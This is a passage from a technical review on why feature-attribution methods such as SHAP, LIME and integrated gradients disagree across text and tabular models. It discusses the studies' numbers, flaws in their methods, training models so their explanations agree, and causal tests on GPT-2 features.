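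Jukić and colleagues repeated much of the comparison without LIME. They confirmed the low agreement in DistilBERT, where integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.10 to 0.13 on four datasets and a Pearson's $r$ of 0.20 to 0.27. But their figures for a BiLSTM of the same design were very different. On SST, the tau between integrated gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.35, whereas Neely and colleagues had found 0.87. The two groups used different pretrained word vectors, but it isn't clear that this explains the gap. The average of 0.43 is therefore much less certain than the low figure for DistilBERT.

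Jukić and colleagues also found that methods agreed less on texts that a model learned easily than on ambiguous ones. This may be because several words in an easy text are each enough to determine the answer, so methods can divide importance among them in many ways. This redundancy may also explain why retrained copies differ.

### Is agreement a sign of quality?

Critics of attention had treated its weak correlation with gradients as evidence against it. Neely and colleagues call this practice "agreement as evaluation" and reject it. If agreement measured quality, at most one of their five methods could be close to the ideal for DistilBERT. They prefer to drop the assumption that there is one ideal ranking.

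The extended version by Neely and colleagues adds two examples. The first is a sentence from SST for which nearly all methods' heat maps highlight "technically" and look similar, but the average tau is 0.01. Like the Rashomon sentence, this is evidence against tau as a measure of agreement rather than evidence that the methods disagree.

In the second, more damaging example, DistilBERT compares "But there are many more who still need our help" with "10,000 people still need our help", and the methods highlight different words. When a prediction depends on how two phrases relate, it is unclear which phrase should rank higher, so several rankings may be equally faithful.

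Two methods can also agree closely because they share a faulty step, as the related pairs show. Both will then make the same mistakes, and a third method that avoids the fault will look like the outlier.

Still, a user with two conflicting lists for one prediction has to choose between them, and knowing that agreement is no measure of quality doesn't help. Krishna and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one explanation and against it under another. The user would trust the model under the first explanation but not under the second.

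Neely and colleagues recommended diagnostic tests of faithfulness in 2021, and in 2022 they added that people should check explanations against their own intuition. Checking against intuition measures plausibility, so it could favour a method that hides a model's strange behaviour. Diagnostic tests leave users with a choice among tests, much like the choice among explanation methods. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares such tests for tabular classifiers and notes that there are so many that users are unsure how to proceed.

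*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) offers a partial solution, arguing that one can judge faithfulness only against a definite claim. "These five words mattered most" is too vague to test, but "Deleting these five words would change the output more than deleting any other five" is definite enough. A plain gradient isn't meant to establish that second claim.

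The same idea helps separate harmless disagreement from disagreement that should worry a user. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a conflict between two methods is informative only if they use the same baseline, change the input in the same way, and define the model's output on partial inputs in the same way. Plain gradients and Kernel SHAP differ on all three, so they should be expected to disagree. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output number and score the same units, such as words rather than word pieces. By this standard, most of the disagreement that Neely and colleagues measured is not evidence of error, but the conflict between the two SHAP procedures is.

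*GRANITE* (2026) attributes the differences to how methods divide the joint effect of several features and whether they credit a feature for information it shares with a correlated one. Joint effects and correlated features are both common in text, as in "not good" and "Hong Kong". *GRANITE* splits a dataset into regions where these effects are small, so the methods give similar answers within each region.

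### How often users meet disagreement, and what they do

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them conflict. The interviewees came from groups and mailing lists for explainable machine learning at three companies, so they probably compare methods more than most data scientists do.

They also measured disagreement on an LSTM that sorts news sentences into four topics, comparing each method's top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. The two methods that agreed most, plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input, shared 61% of those words, compared with the 25% that random lists would share. But most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the words at the same rank. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were mostly 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were only 0.2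 to 0.4.

Agreement between methods can depend as much on the units they score as on the methods themselves. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored a small number of image regions, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over individual pixels.

In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers five pairs of explanations each, for a network that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Participants who saw a conflict picked Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradients multiplied by the input 7% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave for their choices concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation matched their intuition. Few of these reasons involved checking the model. Of the fourteen participants who had met disagreement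 in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve it, and only two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model.

Kernel SHAP was popular with these users even though it agreed least with the other methods on the news classifier. That doesn't make it wrong, but they evidently didn't choose it for its agreement with other methods.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a study of credit risk, found high agreement among the models it compared but weaker agreement between SHAP and LIME. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features, but the rank correlation (tau) for those eight was 0.43, which can't be distinguished from zero with so few features. LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP. Post-hoc methods can therefore make different models look similar while ranking features differently for the same model.

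### Attention as the closest match to DeepLIFT

Attention isn't always the method that differs from the rest. Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, studied two transformers that write summaries, BART for BBC articles from the XSum dataset and PEGASUS for articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. For 500 articles from each dataset, they scored every sentence by attention, DeepLIFT, LIME and Gradient SHAP (another name for Grad-SHAP), and compared the rankings by Spearman's rho.

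| Pair of methods | XSum, BART | CNN/Daily Mail, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and DeepLIFT | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Attention and Gradient SHAP | not printed in the text | 0.44 |
| LIME and Gradient SHAP | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Of all the pairs of methods, attention and DeepLIFT overlapped most in their top sentences on both datasets. Attention's rank correlation was highest with DeepLIFT on XSum and with Gradient SHAP on the other dataset. LIME agreed least with the other methods, although it had agreed most with the others on the LSTM news classifier. Which method looks like the outlier evidently depends on the model, the task and the units.

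The overlap figures overstate the agreement between methods. On XSum, attention and DeepLIFT shared 75% of their top 11 sentences. But an average XSum article has 431 words, or perhaps 20 sentences, and two random lists of 11 out of 20 would share 55% on average. The rank correlation of 0.64 is stronger evidence of agreement, since random rankings would average zero.

Aswani and Shetty then tried to reduce disagreement by grouping each article's sentences by meaning and explaining each group separately. The share of top-four sentences common to attention and DeepLIFT on XSum rose above 85%. But shorter texts raise this share automatically, because two lists of four must have at least three sentences in common in a group of five, and all four in a group of four. The rank correlation for the same pair fell from 0.64 to 0.43, so the apparent gain probably comes mostly from the shorter texts.

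### Training a model until its explanations agree

Instead of choosing between methods, one can change the model so that the choice matters less. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a reward for agreement to the training of small neural networks. The loss to minimise is

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,\bigl[\mu\,s+(1-\mu)\,p\bigr],$$

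where $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $s$ and $p$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between two methods' scores, $\lambda$ sets the importance of agreement, and $\mu$ divides it between the two correlations. (The published formula has a plus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward disagreement and is presumably a slip.)

Training requires derivatives of the scores, so Schwarzschild and colleagues used plain gradients and integrated gradients as the two methods and replaced exact ranks with a smooth approximation. They tested the idea on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. On the California housing data, the share of feature pairs that plain and integrated gradients put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME.

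The table gives test accuracy in percent with $\lambda=0.5$ and $\mu=0.75$. It includes the linear model because, if the network were no more accurate, one could use the linear model instead and read its coefficients.

| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Electricity prices | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

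Accuracy falls by less than two points in every case, but on the housing data the 1.7-point drop is half of the network's advantage over the linear model. When only the Pearson correlation counted ($\mu=0$), accuracy on the housing data dropped to 80.3%, below that of the linear model.

Better agreement would be worthless if the network had learned to produce uninformative explanations. To test for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often a method ranked at least one random feature in its top five. A random ranking would do so about 98% of the time. For SmoothGrad on the bank data, the figure fell from 43.1% to 0.1% with agreement training, and most other figures also fell or barely changed. They conclude that the training doesn't corrupt explanations. The clear exception is SHAP on the housing data, where the figure rose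 from 8.7% to 20.4% as agreement increased. The network may have begun to use the random features, or SHAP may have described the network less well.

Agreement training made the networks more nearly linear, which accounts for part of the effect. But linearity alone wasn't enough, since a standard penalty on large weights made the networks about as linear and left agreement almost unchanged. Plain and integrated gradients can disagree even on a perfectly linear model, because integrated gradients multiply each coefficient by the feature's distance from the baseline and plain gradients do not. Agreement training therefore had to produce functions for which such differences rarely change the ranking of features.

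The result shows that a model's own function partly determines how much explanation methods disagree about it. It doesn't show which method was right about the original network, because the training produced a different network. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't make a model more interpretable, but they value it because it makes the user's choice of method matter less.

Training can also raise agreement when that is not its objective. When Jukić and colleagues applied the tying penalty from the LSTM experiments to DistilBERT, the average tau among their four methods on SST rose from 0.15 to 0.33. The conicity penalty did not raise agreement in DistilBERT, although it had in the BiLSTM.

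*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained large language models to base their answers and their stated explanations on the same words, as measured by LIME or integrated gradients. The improvement mostly appeared only under the method used in training. Across 10,880 examples, the two methods agreed on the best explanation only about 20% of the time.

### Perfect agreement and a causal test

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) shows how far agreement and faithfulness can diverge. Xie and Al-Moubayed scored internal features of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, instead of words. They obtained the features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary of 32,768. They then trained two probes, small classifiers that predict the sentiment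 of SST sentences, on these features. One probe was linear, and the other had a single hidden layer of 32 units.

SHAP, integrated gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline all reduce to the linear SHAP formula, $w_j(x_j-\mu_j)$, when applied to the linear probe, so their rankings correlate perfectly. The average $\mu_j$ is taken over 100 training sentences.

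The three post-hoc methods ranked features differently even on a nonlinear probe with only one hidden layer. Over 116 features, Spearman's rho was 0.80 between integrated gradients and the gradient method, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and the gradient method. None had a correlation above 0.04 with the probe's built-in signal, the size of the weights that leave each feature. The post-hoc methods agreed more with each other than with this signal, probably in part because all three use the factor $x_j-\mu_j$, which the weights lack.

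Xie and Al-Moubayed then raised one feature at a time in GPT-2 at the last token and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table compares these effects with the scores, first by size and then by direction.

| Probe and score | Size of effect (rho) | Direction of effect (rho) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
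| Linear: coefficients | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Nonlinear: SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Nonlinear: integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Nonlinear: gradient × distance from baseline | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Three post-hoc methods agreed perfectly with each other, but they matched the size of the measured effects only weakly and did not match their direction. The built-in coefficients matched the direction better. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods cannot replace a causal test.

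Their conclusion is sound, but the table makes the post-hoc methods look worse than it should. The scores explain the probe, whereas the test measures GPT-2's choice of next word. The scores for the linear probe explain it exactly, so a mismatch with the test results may only mean that the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently.

The failure on direction also has a simpler cause, which is that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed scores over 2,000 sentences. For the linear probe, that average is $w_j$ times the difference between the feature's mean in those sentences and its mean in the 100 training sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is close to zero and its sign, unlike that of $w_j$, is largely due to chance. Scores for single sentences avoid this problem and predicted direction better, though still weakly. Among features active in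 a sentence, their correlation with the effect of removing each feature was 0.14 for the linear probe, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

In a last test, Xie and Al-Moubayed made known edits to sentences and checked whether the scores singled out the internal features that had changed. When they appended a short clause with a sentiment word, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, none large enough to stand out.

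## Trees, linear models and neural networks on tabular data

The 2019 study and most of its successors used text. In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a loan applicant, and each column is a feature, such as age or income. Developers use linear models, tree ensembles and neural networks on the same tables, so explanations are easy to compare across model types. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared explanations for models that predict the same label and still found large differences. Thackshanaramana argues that the main cause is the hypothesis class, which is the set of functions that a type of model can represent.

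### Agreement within and between types of model

Thackshanaramana trained five models with default settings on each of 24 datasets from medicine, finance, physics and other fields. The models were three boosted-tree models (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), a random forest (which averages many separately trained trees) and logistic regression (a linear model). Thackshanaramana kept only the test cases for which all five models predicted the same label (68% on average) and compared the models' SHAP scores by Spearman's rho. The 9,351 cases and ten pairs of models gave 93,510 comparisons, though the ten comparisons for each case are not independent.

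The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree models and 0.42 between a tree model and logistic regression. The difference was significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Across all pairs, 35% of the correlations were below 0.5, and in 77% of comparisons the two models differed on at least one of the top three features.

A separate test added neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rho | Comparisons below 0.5 (%) |
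|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7 |
| Two tree models | 0.72 | 10.0 |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4 |
| Linear model and tree model | 0.53 | 40.1 |
| Neural network and tree model | 0.51 | 48.8 |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9 |

Agreement between two neural networks was barely higher than between a linear model and a tree model, so model type explains little for networks. Thackshanaramana suggests that the cause is the networks' sensitivity to random choices in training, and counts this as a limitation of the theory.

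Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) support that suggestion in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained sets of 100 small networks on three tabular datasets, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, or only which units were randomly switched off during training. For pairs of networks that predicted the same class, the top features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. This tendency appeared with plain gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, so it doesn't depend on one explanation method.

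Older research on predicting software bugs also found neural networks the least consistent. In *The Impact of Class Rebalancing Techniques* (2018), neural networks trained on data with rebalanced classes shared only 23% to 34% of their top variables with the original models. The figures were 55% to 62% for logistic regression and 68% to 71% for random forests.

In the 2019 text study, the SVM and XGBoost were more like each other than like the neural networks, but in the table above the three comparisons between types are nearly equal. One possible reason is that a neural network for text can use word order and context, which the SVM and XGBoost in that study could not. The tabular models all receive the same columns.

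### What changed under LIME

Thackshanaramana repeated the main comparison with LIME on five of the datasets:

| | SHAP, 24 datasets | LIME, 5 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Two tree models | 0.676 | 0.658 |
| Tree model and logistic regression | 0.415 | 0.580 |
| Gap | 0.261 | 0.078 |

The gap shrank because agreement between the two model types rose by 0.165, while agreement among tree models fell by only 0.018. A noisier method would have lowered both. The result resembles the one for text, where LIME increased agreement between different models more consistently than SHAP did.

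The two columns cover different datasets, however, and Thackshanaramana doesn't give separate SHAP results for the five. None of those five has more than 20 features. Under SHAP, trees and logistic regression agreed less on wide tables, averaging 0.287 on the six of the 24 datasets with more than 50 features. If all datasets contributed equally, the other 18 would average about 0.46, so leaving out the widest tables would explain only about a quarter of the rise. The five could still be unusually easy in some other way.

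Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's local linear approximation, which reduces differences between model types by construction. But SHAP scores have the same additive form, so the form alone can't explain why LIME brought the models closer together than SHAP did. Another possible explanation is that LIME normally fits the same kind of regression to every classifier's predicted probabilities, whereas this study used different SHAP algorithms for trees and for logistic regression.

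### Two algorithms and possibly two scales

Thackshanaramana explained the tree models with TreeSHAP, which calculates the scores from the trees themselves, and logistic regression with Kernel SHAP, using 1,000 samples. *XALIGN* (2026) found that these two algorithms sometimes differ in the direction or size of the importance they give a feature, so some of the disagreement between models may come from the SHAP algorithms.

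The algorithms can also explain different outputs. According to SHAP's documentation, the tree algorithm by default explains the log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM, but the probability for scikit-learn random forests. Log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability, so log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 4 to about 98%. SHAP's kernel version explains whatever output the user gives it. Thackshanaramana doesn't report which scale the study used.

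For the same model and case, switching from log-odds to probabilities can reverse SHAP's ranking of the features. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, and SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from two other cases. With only A known, the log-odds are 0 and 10, an average of 5. With only B known, they are both 4, so A ranks higher. As probabilities, the values for A are 0.50 and almost 1.00, an average of 0.75, while both values for B are 0.98, so B ranks higher.

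The algorithms may also fill in missing features differently. Without background cases, TreeSHAP uses the number of training examples that went down each branch, while Kernel SHAP always uses background cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that when features are correlated, as age and account balance often are, methods that account for the correlation can contradict those that ignore it.

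The results follow the same pattern as these differences. The boosted trees agreed with each other at 0.71 to 0.73, with the random forest at 0.59 to 0.61, and with logistic regression at 0.40 to 0.43. If the study used the defaults, the forest's explanations were on a different scale from those of XGBoost and LightGBM, and logistic regression was explained with a different algorithm from all the trees. Five other linear models also agreed poorly with trees, but if Kernel SHAP was used for them too, this doesn't show whether the models or the explainers caused the disagreement. However, neural networks and linear models agreed at only 0.51, even though TreeSHAP can't be used for either.

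Encoding categories as numbers can also affect which features appear important. In Thackshanaramana's case study of 200 people from census data, XGBoost and logistic regression made the same predictions about income but differed on at least one of the top three features for 99.5% of the people. XGBoost's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana doesn't say how marital status was encoded. If it was a single column of arbitrary numbers, such as 0 for divorced and 2 for married, a tree could separate the categories with a few splits, but a linear model could only treat the numbers as a scale. Part of the difference in top features would then come from the encoding.

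### Why reseeded XGBoost agreed perfectly

Thackshanaramana compared models trained on identical data from 20 datasets to rule out random variation in training. XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.37, while two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana calls this the paper's central empirical result and concludes that the entire gap comes from the type of model.

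The perfect score probably shows only that both runs produced the same model, in which case it doesn't measure how much retraining matters. By default, XGBoost uses every training example and every feature for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* mention slight differences between runs from rounding and parallel processing, but these are unrelated to the seed.

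A better baseline for tree models would compare two different programs, such as XGBoost and LightGBM (0.73), or XGBoost models trained on different samples of the data. With either baseline, there would still be a gap between trees and linear models, but it would be smaller than 0.63.

### Education times experience

Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to feature interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the paper's example, an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. XGBoost can learn the product, but logistic regression can only add separate effects, so it spreads importance over education, experience and related features.

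Numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose a salary score is years of education times years of experience, the two are independent, and their averages are 12 and 10. The best linear approximation is 10 × education + 12 × experience − 120. For someone with 16 years of education and 15 of experience, the product is 240 and the linear model gives 220. The missing 20 is the interaction, (16 − 12) × (15 − 10), and SHAP divides it equally between the two features. Now add a professional licence that contributes 45 in both models:

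| SHAP score | Education | Experience | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Model with the product | 50 | 70 | 45 |

The licence ranks above education in the linear model and below it in the other. Both explanations are correct for their own models.

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem that any interaction in the true relationship guarantees a gap, even with unlimited data. It assumes that each model reaches the best function its class allows and that the interacting features are not perfectly correlated. The salary example without the licence is a counterexample, because the interaction adds the same amount to the scores for education and experience, so the two models rank them in the same order for everyone. The proof assumes that an interaction sometimes reverses the sign of a feature's score, which never happens in this example.

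A single feature can create a gap between trees and linear models, although the theorem also rules out any gap without interactions. If a risk is high for the young and the old and low in between, a tree can learn the effect of age but a linear model can't.

The proof that tree models converge on the same SHAP scores is also flawed. According to the proof, models with the same predictions are the same function, and SHAP depends only on the function. By that argument, a tree and a linear model with the same predictions must also have the same scores. But models can predict the same labels with different probabilities, so the argument fails both for this pair and for two tree models.

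Interactions remain a plausible cause of disagreement, but they don't always produce it, and other things can too. Thackshanaramana cites lower agreement in tables with more features as evidence, but the number of features is only a rough guide to interactions. A better test would limit every XGBoost tree to a single split. The ensemble could still learn curved effects of individual features but not interactions between them, so any rise in its agreement with logistic regression would suggest how much interactions had contributed.

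### The same SHAP algorithm for every model

Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used one Kernel SHAP program for all their models, which avoided the problem of different algorithms. The data were 5,964 shipments of medical supplies with 47 features, and the models predicted whether each shipment went by air or by land or sea. The six models were logistic regression, three neural networks, a random forest and gradient-boosted trees. Their average accuracies ranged from 83.3% to 86.8%.

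Models still differed in which features they ranked highest. Balfaqih and Arief averaged each model's importance scores over 20 rounds of training, which removes most of the random variation, and compared the top five features. The Jaccard similarity between models averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.11 to 1, while random lists would score about 0.06. The rank correlations over all 47 features were much higher, at 0.83 to 0.98, because most features scored low in every model.

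However, logistic regression and the two smaller networks relied heavily on the destination country and the kind of product, while the largest network and the tree ensembles relied more on quantity, price, weight and value. The models therefore seem to divide by how flexible they are rather than by whether they are networks. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) reports a similar exception to the split by model type on simulated data, where XGBoost's SHAP scores formed clusters more like a neural network's than like a single decision tree's.

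Each round of training used a new random split of the data, which measures the effect of retraining more fairly than a new XGBoost seed does. From one round to the next, the top five features had a similarity of 0.80 for gradient boosting and 0.76 for the random forest, but only 0.38 for a small network. Over all 47 features, logistic regression was the most stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

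Balfaqih and Arief also replaced each model's top five SHAP features with average values. This changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, compared with 4.7 for random features. They conclude that the models' explanations differ because the models themselves differ. The test shows that each model relies on its own top features, but they didn't test how replacing one model's top features affects another model. If that changed the second model's predictions just as much, the two models would depend on more of the same features than their lists suggest.

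### Coefficients and split gains beside SHAP

Thackshanaramana reports no built-in importance scores, so the study can't show whether trees and linear models agree more under SHAP than when split gains are compared with coefficients. Other research covers parts of that comparison.

Built-in importance scores also mean different things for different models on tabular data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) ranks the same features by a random forest's split-based importance and by logistic regression's coefficients. The forest's scores reflect thresholds and interactions, while each coefficient describes a constant, additive effect on the log-odds.

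For a single linear model, the choice of score may matter little. *Adaptive Protection for Evolutionary Feature Construction in Symbolic Regression* (2026) used either coefficients or SHAP to guide an algorithm that builds new features for linear models, and most comparisons were ties. Ties are unsurprising because a linear model's SHAP scores come directly from its coefficients. Larger differences can appear when a forest is involved. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared a random forest's top SHAP features with a ranking by linear coefficients on seven datasets, and found meaningful disagreement on the Air Quality and California Housing data. This comparison changes both the type of score and the type of model, so it can't separate their effects.

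Correlated features cause some of the disagreement between built-in scores. *The Impact of Correlated Metrics on Defect Models* (2018) found that these features made the top feature inconsistent for both logistic regression and random forests that predict software bugs. After the researchers removed correlated features, the techniques shared at least one top-three feature on 87% to 100% of the datasets. Sharing one feature is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that some differences between built-in rankings disappear without any post-hoc method.

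LIME can leave large differences between models. *Explainable Software Defect Prediction* (2021) compared LIME's explanations of logistic regression with its explanations of five other classifiers. The average share of matching features ranged from 52% for a decision tree to 61% for a neural network. The neural network was the closest to the linear model, which again differs from the pattern in text. Without the models' built-in rankings, we can't tell whether LIME raised or lowered this agreement.

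### What equally accurate models agree on

A Rashomon set is a group of models that perform about equally well. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose keeping only the statements about feature importance that hold for every model in the set. For example, the explanation ranks income above age if every model does, and leaves the two features unranked if the models disagree.

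One example uses five neural networks trained on artificial data. By design, the first two features matter equally at the chosen input, the third matters less and the fourth doesn't matter. The second feature ranked above the first in four of the networks and below it in the fifth. Averaging the scores or the ranks put the second feature first, a difference that doesn't exist in the data. The consensus did not order the first two features relative to each other, but it placed both above the third and fourth.

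Thackshanaramana instead proposes a reliability score for each case, the average correlation between the SHAP scores of all pairs of models. When four models had an average above 0.7, the fifth agreed with them 89% of the time, compared with 34% when the average was below 0.5. These thresholds come from the same datasets as the test. The score also depends on which models are in the group. With four tree models and one linear model, six of the ten pairs consist of two tree models, so adding another boosted tree could raise the score without making the explanation more reliable. Under the rule of Laberge and colleagues, by contrast, an extra model can only remove statements.

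Their calculations cover linear and additive models, kernel ridge regression (a method for fitting smooth curves) and random forests, but only one class at a time. Random forests could therefore agree on a ranking that an equally accurate linear model contradicts. Balfaqih and Arief more simply advise acting only on features that lead in every candidate model, whatever its class. In their data, these included the quantity shipped and whether the destination was Nigeria.

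Such a consensus is more useful for learning about the data than for explaining one decision. If XGBoost turns down a loan application because of an interaction that a linear model can't represent, the consensus may leave out the actual reason.
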